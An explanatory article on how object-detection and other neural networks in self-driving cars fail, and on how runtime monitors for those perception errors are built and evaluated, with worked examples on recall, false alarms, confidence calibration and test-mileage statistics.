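# How neural networks fail in self-driving cars, and how runtime monitors are built to catch the failures

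## The neural networks in a self-driving car and what a runtime monitor does

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes itself, on some roads or on all of them, using cameras and other sensors. Deep neural networks interpret most of the sensor data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Some driving tasks, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, have no other workable solution. But a network produces an answer for every input, and a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

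A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside a neural network while the car drives and raises an alarm when the network is likely to be wrong. Engineers have long used monitors in other machines. A factory robot, for example, may have one that compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that traditional monitors check what a machine is about to do and are often designed on the assumption that it has perceived its surroundings correctly. A monitor for a driving network has to check whether the perception is correct.

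### From sensor data to steering

Researchers often test driving networks on NuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each twenty seconds long. Six cameras and one lidar recorded each scene. The camera images are grids of coloured pixels that don't directly measure distance. The lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which produces a cloud of points, but only a few of those points may fall on a small or distant object.

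Suppose that such a car approaches a parked van as a pedestrian steps out from behind it. In a modular system, one camera frame and one lidar sweep pass through the following stages:

1. Detection. A network finds the road users around the car. CenterPoint, a common lidar detector, arranges the points on a grid seen from above, passes the grid through successive layers of computation and puts out a list of boxes. Each box has a class (such as "pedestrian"), a position, a size and a confidence score. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are the network's internal activations.
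2. Lane recognition. Another network marks the lane lines and the edges of the road in the camera frame.
3. Localisation. Software matches the lidar points or visible landmarks to a stored map, and combines the result with satellite positioning and wheel speeds to work out where the car is.
4. Prediction. The system links boxes from successive frames into tracks and forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds.
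5. Planning. The planner chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the forecast positions and obey the traffic rules.
6. Control. A controller turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands.

A mistake early in this chain affects the later stages. If the detector outputs no box for the pedestrian, the prediction stage has no track to extend, and the planner computes a path through space that appears empty. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call this kind of failure silent because the planner receives no signal that an object is missing.

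An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these stages with one network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The driving policy is the part of any system that turns what the car has perceived into a path or into steering and braking. It is a separate stage in a modular car but merges with perception in an end-to-end one. Engineers can then train the whole network for good driving, and no information is lost by reducing the scene to a hand-designed list of boxes partway through. However, a monitor may have no list of boxes to compare with the lidar points. Some end-to-end networks also output boxes and lane lines, but the planned path need not depend on them.

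Engineers can train a driving policy on recordings of human driving, by trial and error in a simulator, or both. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai uses simulation for the later part of training. The company says in its quarterly results notice, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that pre-training gives its "AI driver" basic skills and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) then takes it beyond the limits of human driving data.

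### Who has to watch the road

The word "self-driving" covers cars that need constant supervision and cars with nobody at the wheel. The usual way to separate them is the scale from 0 to 5 in SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during one trip.

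At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, sums this up as "you drive, you monitor". At level 3, the system drives, and the person must take over when it signals them to. At level 4, the system needs no human driver, but it works only within a limited service area. A level 5 system would drive without a human on all roads and in all conditions, but no company offers one.

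A feature's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which engineers mean it to work. For example, Mercedes-Benz sold a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams at up to 40 miles per hour, but withdrew it in January 2026.

Most cars available to private buyers are at level 2 or below. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise all need a supervising driver. NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times. That was slightly too broad in 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* listed level 3 as available in select passenger vehicles.

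Robotaxi companies run cars without human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 US cities by early September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. Tesla started more recently. In August, Bonk (2026) reported only that Tesla's Austin cars appeared to run without supervisors, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. By early November, Tesla offered rides with no supervisor in the car in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

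Three Chinese companies also run large robotaxi operations. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October, and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), a business report on Pony.ai and its rivals.

The level of automation determines what an alarm can achieve. In a level 2 car, a monitor can alert the person who is already supervising. A robotaxi has to respond itself, because there is no driver to fall back on at level 4 and above, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes in its table of hazards.

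### What can go wrong

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of monitoring methods, sorts the problems with perception networks into in-distribution errors, out-of-distribution inputs and attacks.

An in-distribution error is a mistake on an input similar to the training data. It can happen because the network has too little capacity for its task, or because it learned accidental patterns in the training examples. Such errors are common. Yatbaz and colleagues ran the CenterPoint detector on 6,019 frames from NuScenes and checked a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. In 918 frames, about 15%, CenterPoint failed to match at least one road user in that corridor. The count includes any object without a box of the right class within three metres, so some of those failures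 may be badly placed boxes rather than missed objects.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not cover. Ferreira and colleagues give several driving examples. A dog may cross the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs, so the network cannot classify it correctly. An overturned truck belongs to a known class, but the training data may not have included trucks in that position. Fog, snow, darkness or a faulty camera can degrade the image of an ordinary street. These problems call for different remedies. A backup sensor can help when a camera fails, but it does not help the network recognize an overturned truck.

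These inputs can occur well inside the operational design domain. For example, a dog can run across a street at noon even if a robotaxi company has approved its cars for that street in daylight.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the network fail. The attacker may change the digital image or the scene itself. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of black lines painted on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane. They treat attacks as a separate threat partly because an input designed to fool the network is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor too.

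### An anomaly is not the same as an error

An anomaly is an input, internal state or output that differs markedly from what was normal in earlier driving. Many monitors look for anomalies because their designers assume that a network does well on familiar data and badly on everything else. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows why that assumption is unsafe.

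One illustration uses a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as "truck" and "frog". It classified 93.7% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, and 80.4% when they were brightened by a factor of two. An alarm on every brightened photograph would therefore have been unnecessary about four times out of five, because the input was anomalous but the network made no error. The network also got about 6% of the unaltered photographs wrong, although nothing about them was unusual. On the road, a detector might similarly find every vehicle while the car drives into low sun, or miss a cyclist on a clear afternoon.

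Guérin and colleagues conclude that the right target for a monitor is the error. In their notation f(x) is the network's answer for an input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer. The perfect monitor m\* is then

m\*(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and m\*(x) = 1 otherwise,

where 1 means an alarm. This target depends on the network: replace f with a better network, and fewer inputs deserve an alarm. The boundary of the training distribution depends only on the data, and it is hard to draw in any case, since nobody can say exactly how bright a photograph must be before it counts as a new kind of input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, adopts the same target.

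The definition is clear for a classifier, because each answer is right or wrong. For object detection, designers must also decide which mistakes matter. Missing a parked car at 50 metres and missing a pedestrian at 10 metres both make f(x) differ from Ω(x), so a monitor that strictly followed the formula would treat them alike.

### Where a monitor attaches

Schotschneider and colleagues group monitors by where they get their data. Sensor data x goes into the network, the early layers turn it into internal activations z, and the later layers turn those into an output y. A monitor can read x, z or y without changing the network, so engineers don't have to retrain it.

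An input monitor examines the camera frame or the lidar sweep. For example, it may use a second network trained to reconstruct normal images and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The survey rates input monitors as effective for obvious anomalies and weak on subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. They also don't observe how the driving network processes the input, so they cannot tell a harmless anomaly from a harmful one.

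A monitor can compare the network's internal activations with those from training. A simple version stores the range of values each unit produced during training and flags any new value outside it. Such monitors can show more about the cause of an error, but they often need a lot of computing power. They also need access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not grant.

An output monitor checks the network's finished boxes, lanes or path, for example by their confidence scores or by whether they agree with one another. It works even when the network's internals can't be inspected. It can miss errors, though, because networks can be highly confident and wrong, and an object the detector missed may leave no box to check.

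According to the survey, internal monitoring covers the three kinds of trouble most broadly. The survey based this rating on a review of sixteen published methods, without testing them against each other. Many had been tested only on small images of digits, objects or traffic signs, and only one was built to catch missed objects. Schotschneider and colleagues found no single monitor that covers every risk and recommend combining several.

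### How to score a monitor

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free frames that it flags. The table shows results for a hypothetical monitor on 100 frames. Of these, 15 contain a failure, roughly the same proportion as in the NuScenes test.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a failure | 12 | 3 | 15 |
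| Failure-free frames | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| All frames | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Recall is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 17 out of 85 failure-free frames, or 20%, but 17 of the 29 alarms are false, or 59%. Failure-free frames outnumber frames with failures by so much that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

Neither figure means much alone, because a monitor that flags every frame has a recall of 100%. One simple baseline in the study by Yatbaz and colleagues flagged 98% of the frames with a failure and 99% of those without.

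Most monitors give each frame a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a score triggers the alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the scores without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a random failure frame scores higher than a random failure-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 frames in the table form 15 × 85 = 1,275 pairs of one failure frame and one failure-free frame. If the failure frame has the higher score in 1,020 of them, AUROC is 0.8.

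AUROC covers every threshold, so it can be a poor guide to how a monitor performs at the one a car would use. The best version of TRIM, the missed-object monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built, reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 80% of the failures, it also flagged about 50% of the failure-free frames. At that rate, the frames in the table would produce about 43 false alarms instead of 17. NuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so all of these false alarms would occur within 50 seconds of driving.

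## Deciding whether a separate monitor is needed

A monitor that raises dozens of false alarms in under a minute needs a strong justification. The usual justification is that a network's own confidence does not reliably reveal its errors, and that engineers cannot find all the errors by testing before release. Both claims are largely right, but they don't show that any particular monitor will help.

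### What a confidence score measures

A classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows. Most classifiers then turn the scores into percentages with a function called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose an object scores 8 for "car", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian". The confidence for "car" is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹) = 2,981 / (2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.997,

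or 99.7%. The percentages always add up to 100, so softmax shares out all of the confidence among the known classes even if the object is a horse. Only the differences between the scores matter. Scores of −2, −8 and −9 also give "car" 99.7%, although all three are low. The figure means that "car" beat the other classes on the list by a wide margin, which is possible even when the object looks nothing like a car.

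Some detectors, including CenterPoint, score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can get a low score for every class. That helps only if unfamiliar objects do get low scores, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network, confidence can approach 100% as inputs get further from anything in training. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The proof works as follows:

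1. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score for class k is a simple linear function, v_k · x + a_k.
2. Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number β moves it outwards along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
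3. In that last region the score for class k is β(v_k · x) + a_k, so the gap between the top class and the next grows in proportion to β.
4. Softmax turns an ever-growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.3β, the confidence is 57% at β = 1, 95% at β = 10 and 99.99% at β = 30. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical coefficients v_k in the same region. Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely to break that condition.

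Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a detector will be overconfident about a foggy street. The evidence for that kind of failure is experimental. They cite earlier reports of high confidence on meaningless images, on images from outside the training distribution and in a medical diagnosis task.

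### What calibration can fix

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Neural networks are often overconfident, even on familiar inputs. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the scores 8, 2 and 1 by 3 reduces the confidence for "car" from 99.7% to 81%. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled examples.

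This works only for inputs similar to those examples. In the ReLU proof, the gap between scores grows without limit as an input moves farther out, so if the gap is divided by 3, an input only has to be about three times as far out to reach the same confidence. Calibration also describes averages. If a car's detector produces 1,000 boxes at 90% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the scores don't show which ones.

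A different network design or training method can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, divides its confidence almost evenly among the classes when an input is far from all the stored examples. They proposed a change to training for ordinary networks. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the procedure searches near each one for the version that produces the highest confidence, then adjusts the network to lower that confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. The experiments used small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, which are much simpler than street scenes.

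Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can't flag an object the network missed, because an object without a box has no score. Engineers usually set the detector to discard boxes that score below a cutoff, so a monitor with access to the discarded boxes may find one for the missed object. Sometimes, though, the network doesn't produce even a low-scoring box. A later section covers measurements of how well confidence scores work as an alarm.

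### What test driving can prove

If the network cannot report its own errors, engineers can't count on finding them all before release either. Ferreira and colleagues list several obstacles besides overconfidence. Engineers have no written specification of "pedestrian" to test a network against, and they can't easily trace an answer to its cause. A camera image also contains so many pixel values that nobody can check every situation in the operational design domain.

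An alternative is to drive the finished car for long enough to show that dangerous errors are rare. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far that would be in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a fleet must drive so far that a rate of F would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

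(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles.

That distance looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. But by late October 2026 Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to Alphabet's chief executive, as reported in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

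Waymo's total completes the proof only if nobody died in a crash involving its cars, whoever caused it, because the human figure counts every death. By the same reasoning, one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The human figure also covers all roads, weather and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is a loose comparison for taxis that work in selected cities.

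The 275 million miles would also show only that the cars are no worse than the human average. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances for harder questions and for injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
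| Own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Waymo has therefore driven enough miles for a useful comparison of injury rates with human drivers, but not for a precise comparison of death rates. Other American fleets have driven far fewer miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in early December, and that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Even with no deaths, 10 million miles would only show that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, a limit 27 times the human rate.

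### Software updates and new cities

The calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same car in the same conditions, but a software update changes the car. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so collecting a fresh 275 million miles after an update would take more than 16 months. Engineers would release other updates in that time. The earlier miles are still some evidence about the updated car, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged, but engineers have to judge how much weight to give them because the formula can't determine it. A small change to a network's training can also alter its outputs in situations that the engineers didn't mean to affect.

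New places raise a similar problem, because miles driven in Phoenix are weaker evidence about a city with snow, trams or different road markings. At the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It was also adding nearly 250 square miles to its existing service areas within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

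A large mileage total can also hide a poor record in one setting. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Suppose 1% of a fleet's 300 million miles, or 3 million miles, were driven through construction zones. Even with no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that the death rate there is below 100 per 100 million miles, which is about 92 times the human average.

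Simulation can supply more of these rare situations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company runs tens of billions of simulated miles and uses closed-loop tests, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Waymo says it uses simulation because nobody can find every rare case on the road, a point that critics of road testing also make. But a simulator can only test situations that its designers, or the models they trained, can generate, and its images must be realistic enough to cause the same perception errors as real ones.

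All this supports monitoring a car after release, but not necessarily with an onboard component. A company can also study recorded trips and correct the network. Schotschneider and colleagues call retraining for each new failure impractical in deployed systems, which seems too strong a claim for a robotaxi company that can update its whole fleet. But an update arrives after the failure, so only an onboard monitor could help the first car that encounters the problem.

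### Better networks instead of monitors

A developer could spend the money on improving the driving network instead of on a monitor. More data and larger models remove some errors but not others, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) show with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A car may misread a rare sign because its training set contains only a few pictures of it, and more pictures would help. It may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A larger model or different settings might fix that. But a car developed for Europe can't be expected to recognise a Chinese sign, and more European data will not change this.

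Some training data is too dangerous or expensive to collect, and roads keep changing after the training set is complete. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a way to check that the assumptions in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) still hold while the system is in use.

Waymo has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones and says that this works better, yet it also runs a separate AI-based safety layer on the car. This layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one. Waymo calls it "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. Waymo's post does not compare the car with and without the layer, so it shows what the company's engineers believe but not how much the layer contributes. Because Waymo's cars have this layer, their good record cannot show that a car is safe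 without a separate check.

A stronger argument against a separate monitor is that a larger share of its alarms are false when the detector fails less often. The hypothetical monitor from the previous section had 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and 59% of its alarms were false when the detector failed on 15% of frames. If a better detector fails on only 1%, then 1,000 frames include 10 failures, of which the monitor catches 8, and 990 failure-free frames, of which it flags 198. About 96% of the alarms are now false. A useful monitor can therefore become a nuisance as the detector improves, unless engineers improve the monitor at the same rate.

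### When the monitor shares the network's weaknesses

Many monitors are themselves neural networks, often trained on the same data as the network they check, so a vehicle type absent from that data may cause both to fail. Even generative models, which are networks that learn what normal data looks like, can fail to recognise abnormal data. Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which such models assigned high probability to inputs from outside their training distribution. For that reason, they chose to modify the classifier instead of adding a second model.

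A good test result does not rule out a weakness shared by the detector and the monitor. Suppose the detector fails on 150 of 1,000 test frames and the monitor catches 120 of those failures, for a recall of 80%. That figure reflects only the shared weaknesses that occur in the test frames. If the car then moves to a new city, an unfamiliar type of delivery vehicle might cause 50 more failures per 1,000 frames, none of which the monitor catches. Recall would fall to 120 out of 200, or 60%, and the 50 additional misses would be the kind of unusual failure that justified adding the monitor.

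Engineers traditionally keep a monitor simple so that they can check it thoroughly. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, but their example of emergency braking shows why it is hard to achieve in a self-driving car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A basic laser sensor can detect an object but can't tell whether it is a pedestrian or a vehicle, and a car that stopped for every detected object would be almost unusable. A camera image contains the missing information, but extracting it takes another neural network.

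Engineers can still make the monitor partly independent by giving it a different sensor, different training data or an easier job than the detector's. For example, checking whether lidar points in the car's path lie outside all of the detector's boxes does not require identifying the object. The monitor's inputs also have to be independent of the detector. A safety layer that checks the planned path against the detector's own list of road users will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list, however carefully engineers have verified the layer.

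### What a monitor must add

A monitor is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm its false alarms cause. Let p be the share of frames with a failure, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate. If H is the average harm avoided by catching a failure and C is the average cost of a false alarm, the condition is

p · r · H > (1 − p) · a · C.

If a monitor has 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and failures occur on 15% of frames, H must be more than 1.4 times C. If failures occur on 1% of frames, H must be more than about 25 times C. Whether the monitor is worth adding depends heavily on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing slightly does little harm, while braking hard on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. H can be small because many perception failures are harmless and some alarms come too late for the car to respond. Real systems combine evidence from several frames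 before acting, so engineers would apply the condition to whole incidents rather than single frames.

A new monitor should be compared with the simplest alternative, usually an alarm based on the detector's own confidence. If that alarm already catches 90 of the 120 failures that the new monitor catches, the new monitor adds only 30. It is worth adding only if catching those 30 outweighs its extra false alarms, computing time and engineering effort. This is most likely if the 30 include missed objects close to the car's path, for which the detector may have produced no confidence score.

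## Listing the ways object detection fails

A monitor can catch a missed object only if the miss leaves a trace, and whether it does depends on the step at which the detector lost the object.

### How a detector produces boxes

In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues describe four steps that most camera detectors of the time shared. They studied two common designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

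1. Features. The first layers turn the pixels into maps of visual features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects.
2. Candidate boxes. The detector lays a dense grid of boxes of various sizes and shapes over these maps. RetinaNet keeps them all, which makes 163,206 candidates for an image of 640 × 480 pixels. Faster R-CNN uses a small extra network to rate how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind, and keeps the best 1,000.
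3. Refinement and scoring. One component adjusts the edges of each candidate to fit the object. Another scores the candidate for each class, and the detector discards it as background if no class score reaches a cut-off.
4. Removal of duplicates. Several candidates usually cover the same object. The detector keeps the one with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest. As *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains, it does this separately for each class. The procedure is called non-maximum suppression.

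The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal boxes are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share 2/3 of a box's area and cover 4/3, so the overlap is 0.5. When the overlap is greater than that, detectors often delete the box with the lower score. Two pedestrians walking very close together can therefore be left with a single box.

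Lidar detectors follow a similar sequence. CenterPoint computes features on a top-down grid, then estimates for each class how likely each cell is to contain the centre of an object. It takes the peaks as candidates, drops those that score below a cut-off, and removes duplicates. If no laser pulse comes back from an object, its cells are empty and the network has no data from which to detect it.

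Miller and colleagues traced the objects that two detectors missed in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each detector missed roughly 30% of the 36,335 objects, and the table shows where the misses occurred.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Refinement moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The detector scored the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
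| The detector scored the object as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal deleted the correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Each cause's share of the misses depends on the setting. In images that robots recorded underground, background scoring caused 83% to 95% of the misses. Newer designs such as DETR don't use a grid of candidates, so the table does not apply to them.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for candidate regions that Faster R-CNN's extra network rated highly but ended up without a box. They report that this network had picked out the object in every case of background scoring. That is partly true by definition, because they counted a miss as background scoring only if a candidate had covered the object. Most of the 1,000 candidates in an image contain no object, so a monitor would still have to find the few useful ones.

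Lowering the score cut-off recovers some missed objects but adds false boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured this trade-off with YOLOv8x, an unmodified camera detector, on BDD100K, an American collection of driving images. A cut-off chosen to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Reducing night-time misses to 20% required a cut-off so low that the detector produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. For 11% to 18% of objects, there was no matching box even at a score of 0.001, so the discarded boxes cannot be used to recover them.

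A detector can even return no boxes at all when people are in view. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for such silent failures. Like TRIM, it checks the network's internal activations for signs of them.

### Occlusion

Occlusion means that something hides part or all of an object. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a camera detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 3% of the fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in the miss rate.

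Which part of the body is hidden also matters. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared miss rates for several pedestrian detectors trained on city street scenes. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding joints in the lower body, as a parked car does when a person stands behind it, raised it most.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes pedestrians hidden by their surroundings from those hidden by other pedestrians. In a crowd, less of each person is visible, and the detector may also delete a correct box as a duplicate. A better feature network might help detect partly hidden people, but preventing the wrong deletions requires changing how duplicates are removed.

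Occlusion reduces the number of points a lidar records on an object. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) recorded passing road users with lidars mounted beside the road. Units with 80 or 128 beams sometimes still recorded tens to hundreds of points on a partly hidden object, but in some frames where the object was heavily occluded, the count fell below ten.

If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the car's track of them suddenly ends, and a monitor can treat the space behind the van as possibly occupied. A pedestrian who was behind the van from the start leaves no such track. *Occlusion for Free* uses a single image. It estimates a pedestrian's distance in two ways and treats disagreement as evidence of occlusion. Among detected pedestrians, this method distinguished the heavily hidden from the fully visible with an AUROC of 0.909. But it needs a bounding box to start from, so in normal operation it can't flag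 the 27% that the detector missed.

### Distance and sparse lidar returns

An object twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall, so it should receive about a quarter as many laser pulses from a lidar. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) examines one frame in which a car at 14 metres received about 2,000 lidar points and a car at 63 metres received 39. By that rule, the farther car should have received about 99. It may have stood at a different angle or been partly hidden, and some pulses may have come back too weak to register. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 63 metres in about 2.2 seconds.

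*A2RL Vmax* (2026), an autonomous racing dataset, shows the same decline over many more frames. Beyond about 80 metres, most cars had fewer than 100 lidar points, and some at 200 metres had only 10. According to Beuck and colleagues, the designers of SECOND, a widely used lidar detector, noted that it misses many distant cars with fewer than 10 points.

Researchers usually report detector performance as average precision (AP), which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, over all score cut-offs. A perfect AP is 100. CRN, a detector that combines cameras with radar, reached an AP of only 7.0 for cars 60 to 100 metres away in NuScenes. Beuck and colleagues report that it still did better than the lidar detector CenterPoint on cars 30 to 100 metres away.

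Sparse points are less of a problem if each one carries more information. *AevaScenes* (2026) used a lidar that also measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the car. For moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away with only 5 to 10 lidar points each, adding this speed raised AP by 27 to 37 points when detectors were given a single frame. With five frames, the gain was only 4 to 7 points, presumably because five frames already show much of the motion.

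When a detector misses a distant object, it often outputs no box for it, but the object may come into range a second later. The new track then starts closer to the car than it should have, and a monitor can use this to detect the miss only after the fact. A radar return with no matching box can be an earlier sign of the miss.

### Fog, rain, snow, glare and night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,134 images of real fog, rain, snow and night from another driving dataset, ACDC. Compared with clear-weather test images, average precision (AP) fell by at most 3% in fog, by 16% to 24% in snow, by 19% to 35% in rain and by 50% to 63% at night.

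The averages combine classes with very different losses. YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather AP, lost 22% of its AP for cars at night, 35% for pedestrians, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. The figures for large vehicles are uncertain because the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

The pedestrian results are the most troubling for runtime monitoring. YOLO11m found 55% of pedestrians on clear days and 36% at night, but the share of its pedestrian boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Across all classes, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 2.1 to 1.4 percentage points. That gap covers only the boxes the detector reports, so a monitor that checked those boxes for poor calibration would have found nothing wrong, even though the share of pedestrians detected fell by about a third.

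These drops are probably larger than a production car would see, because Mahin and colleagues deliberately left bad weather out of the training data. They also compared American clear-weather images with Swiss bad-weather images, so some of the drop may come from differences in cameras and streets. In rain, YOLO11m lost 52% of its AP for buses but only 6% for cars, and unfamiliar bus designs could be part of the reason.

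Fog's small effect on AP can also hide an increase in missed objects. AP is calculated across all score cut-offs, but a car uses only one. If fog lowers all scores by a similar amount, AP hardly changes, but more objects fall below the car's cut-off. When Taylor and colleagues used one cut-off for all weather in a different set of images, misses in fog rose to 25%, above their limit of 20%.

Researchers can train a detector on clean data, then test it on the same scene with and without artificial corruption, which avoids the problem of comparing different streets. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, which applies 27 kinds of corruption, including fog, rain and strong sunlight, to camera and lidar data, each at five levels of severity. Simulated fog may not affect a network the way real fog does, so the paper also uses recordings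 from real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres.

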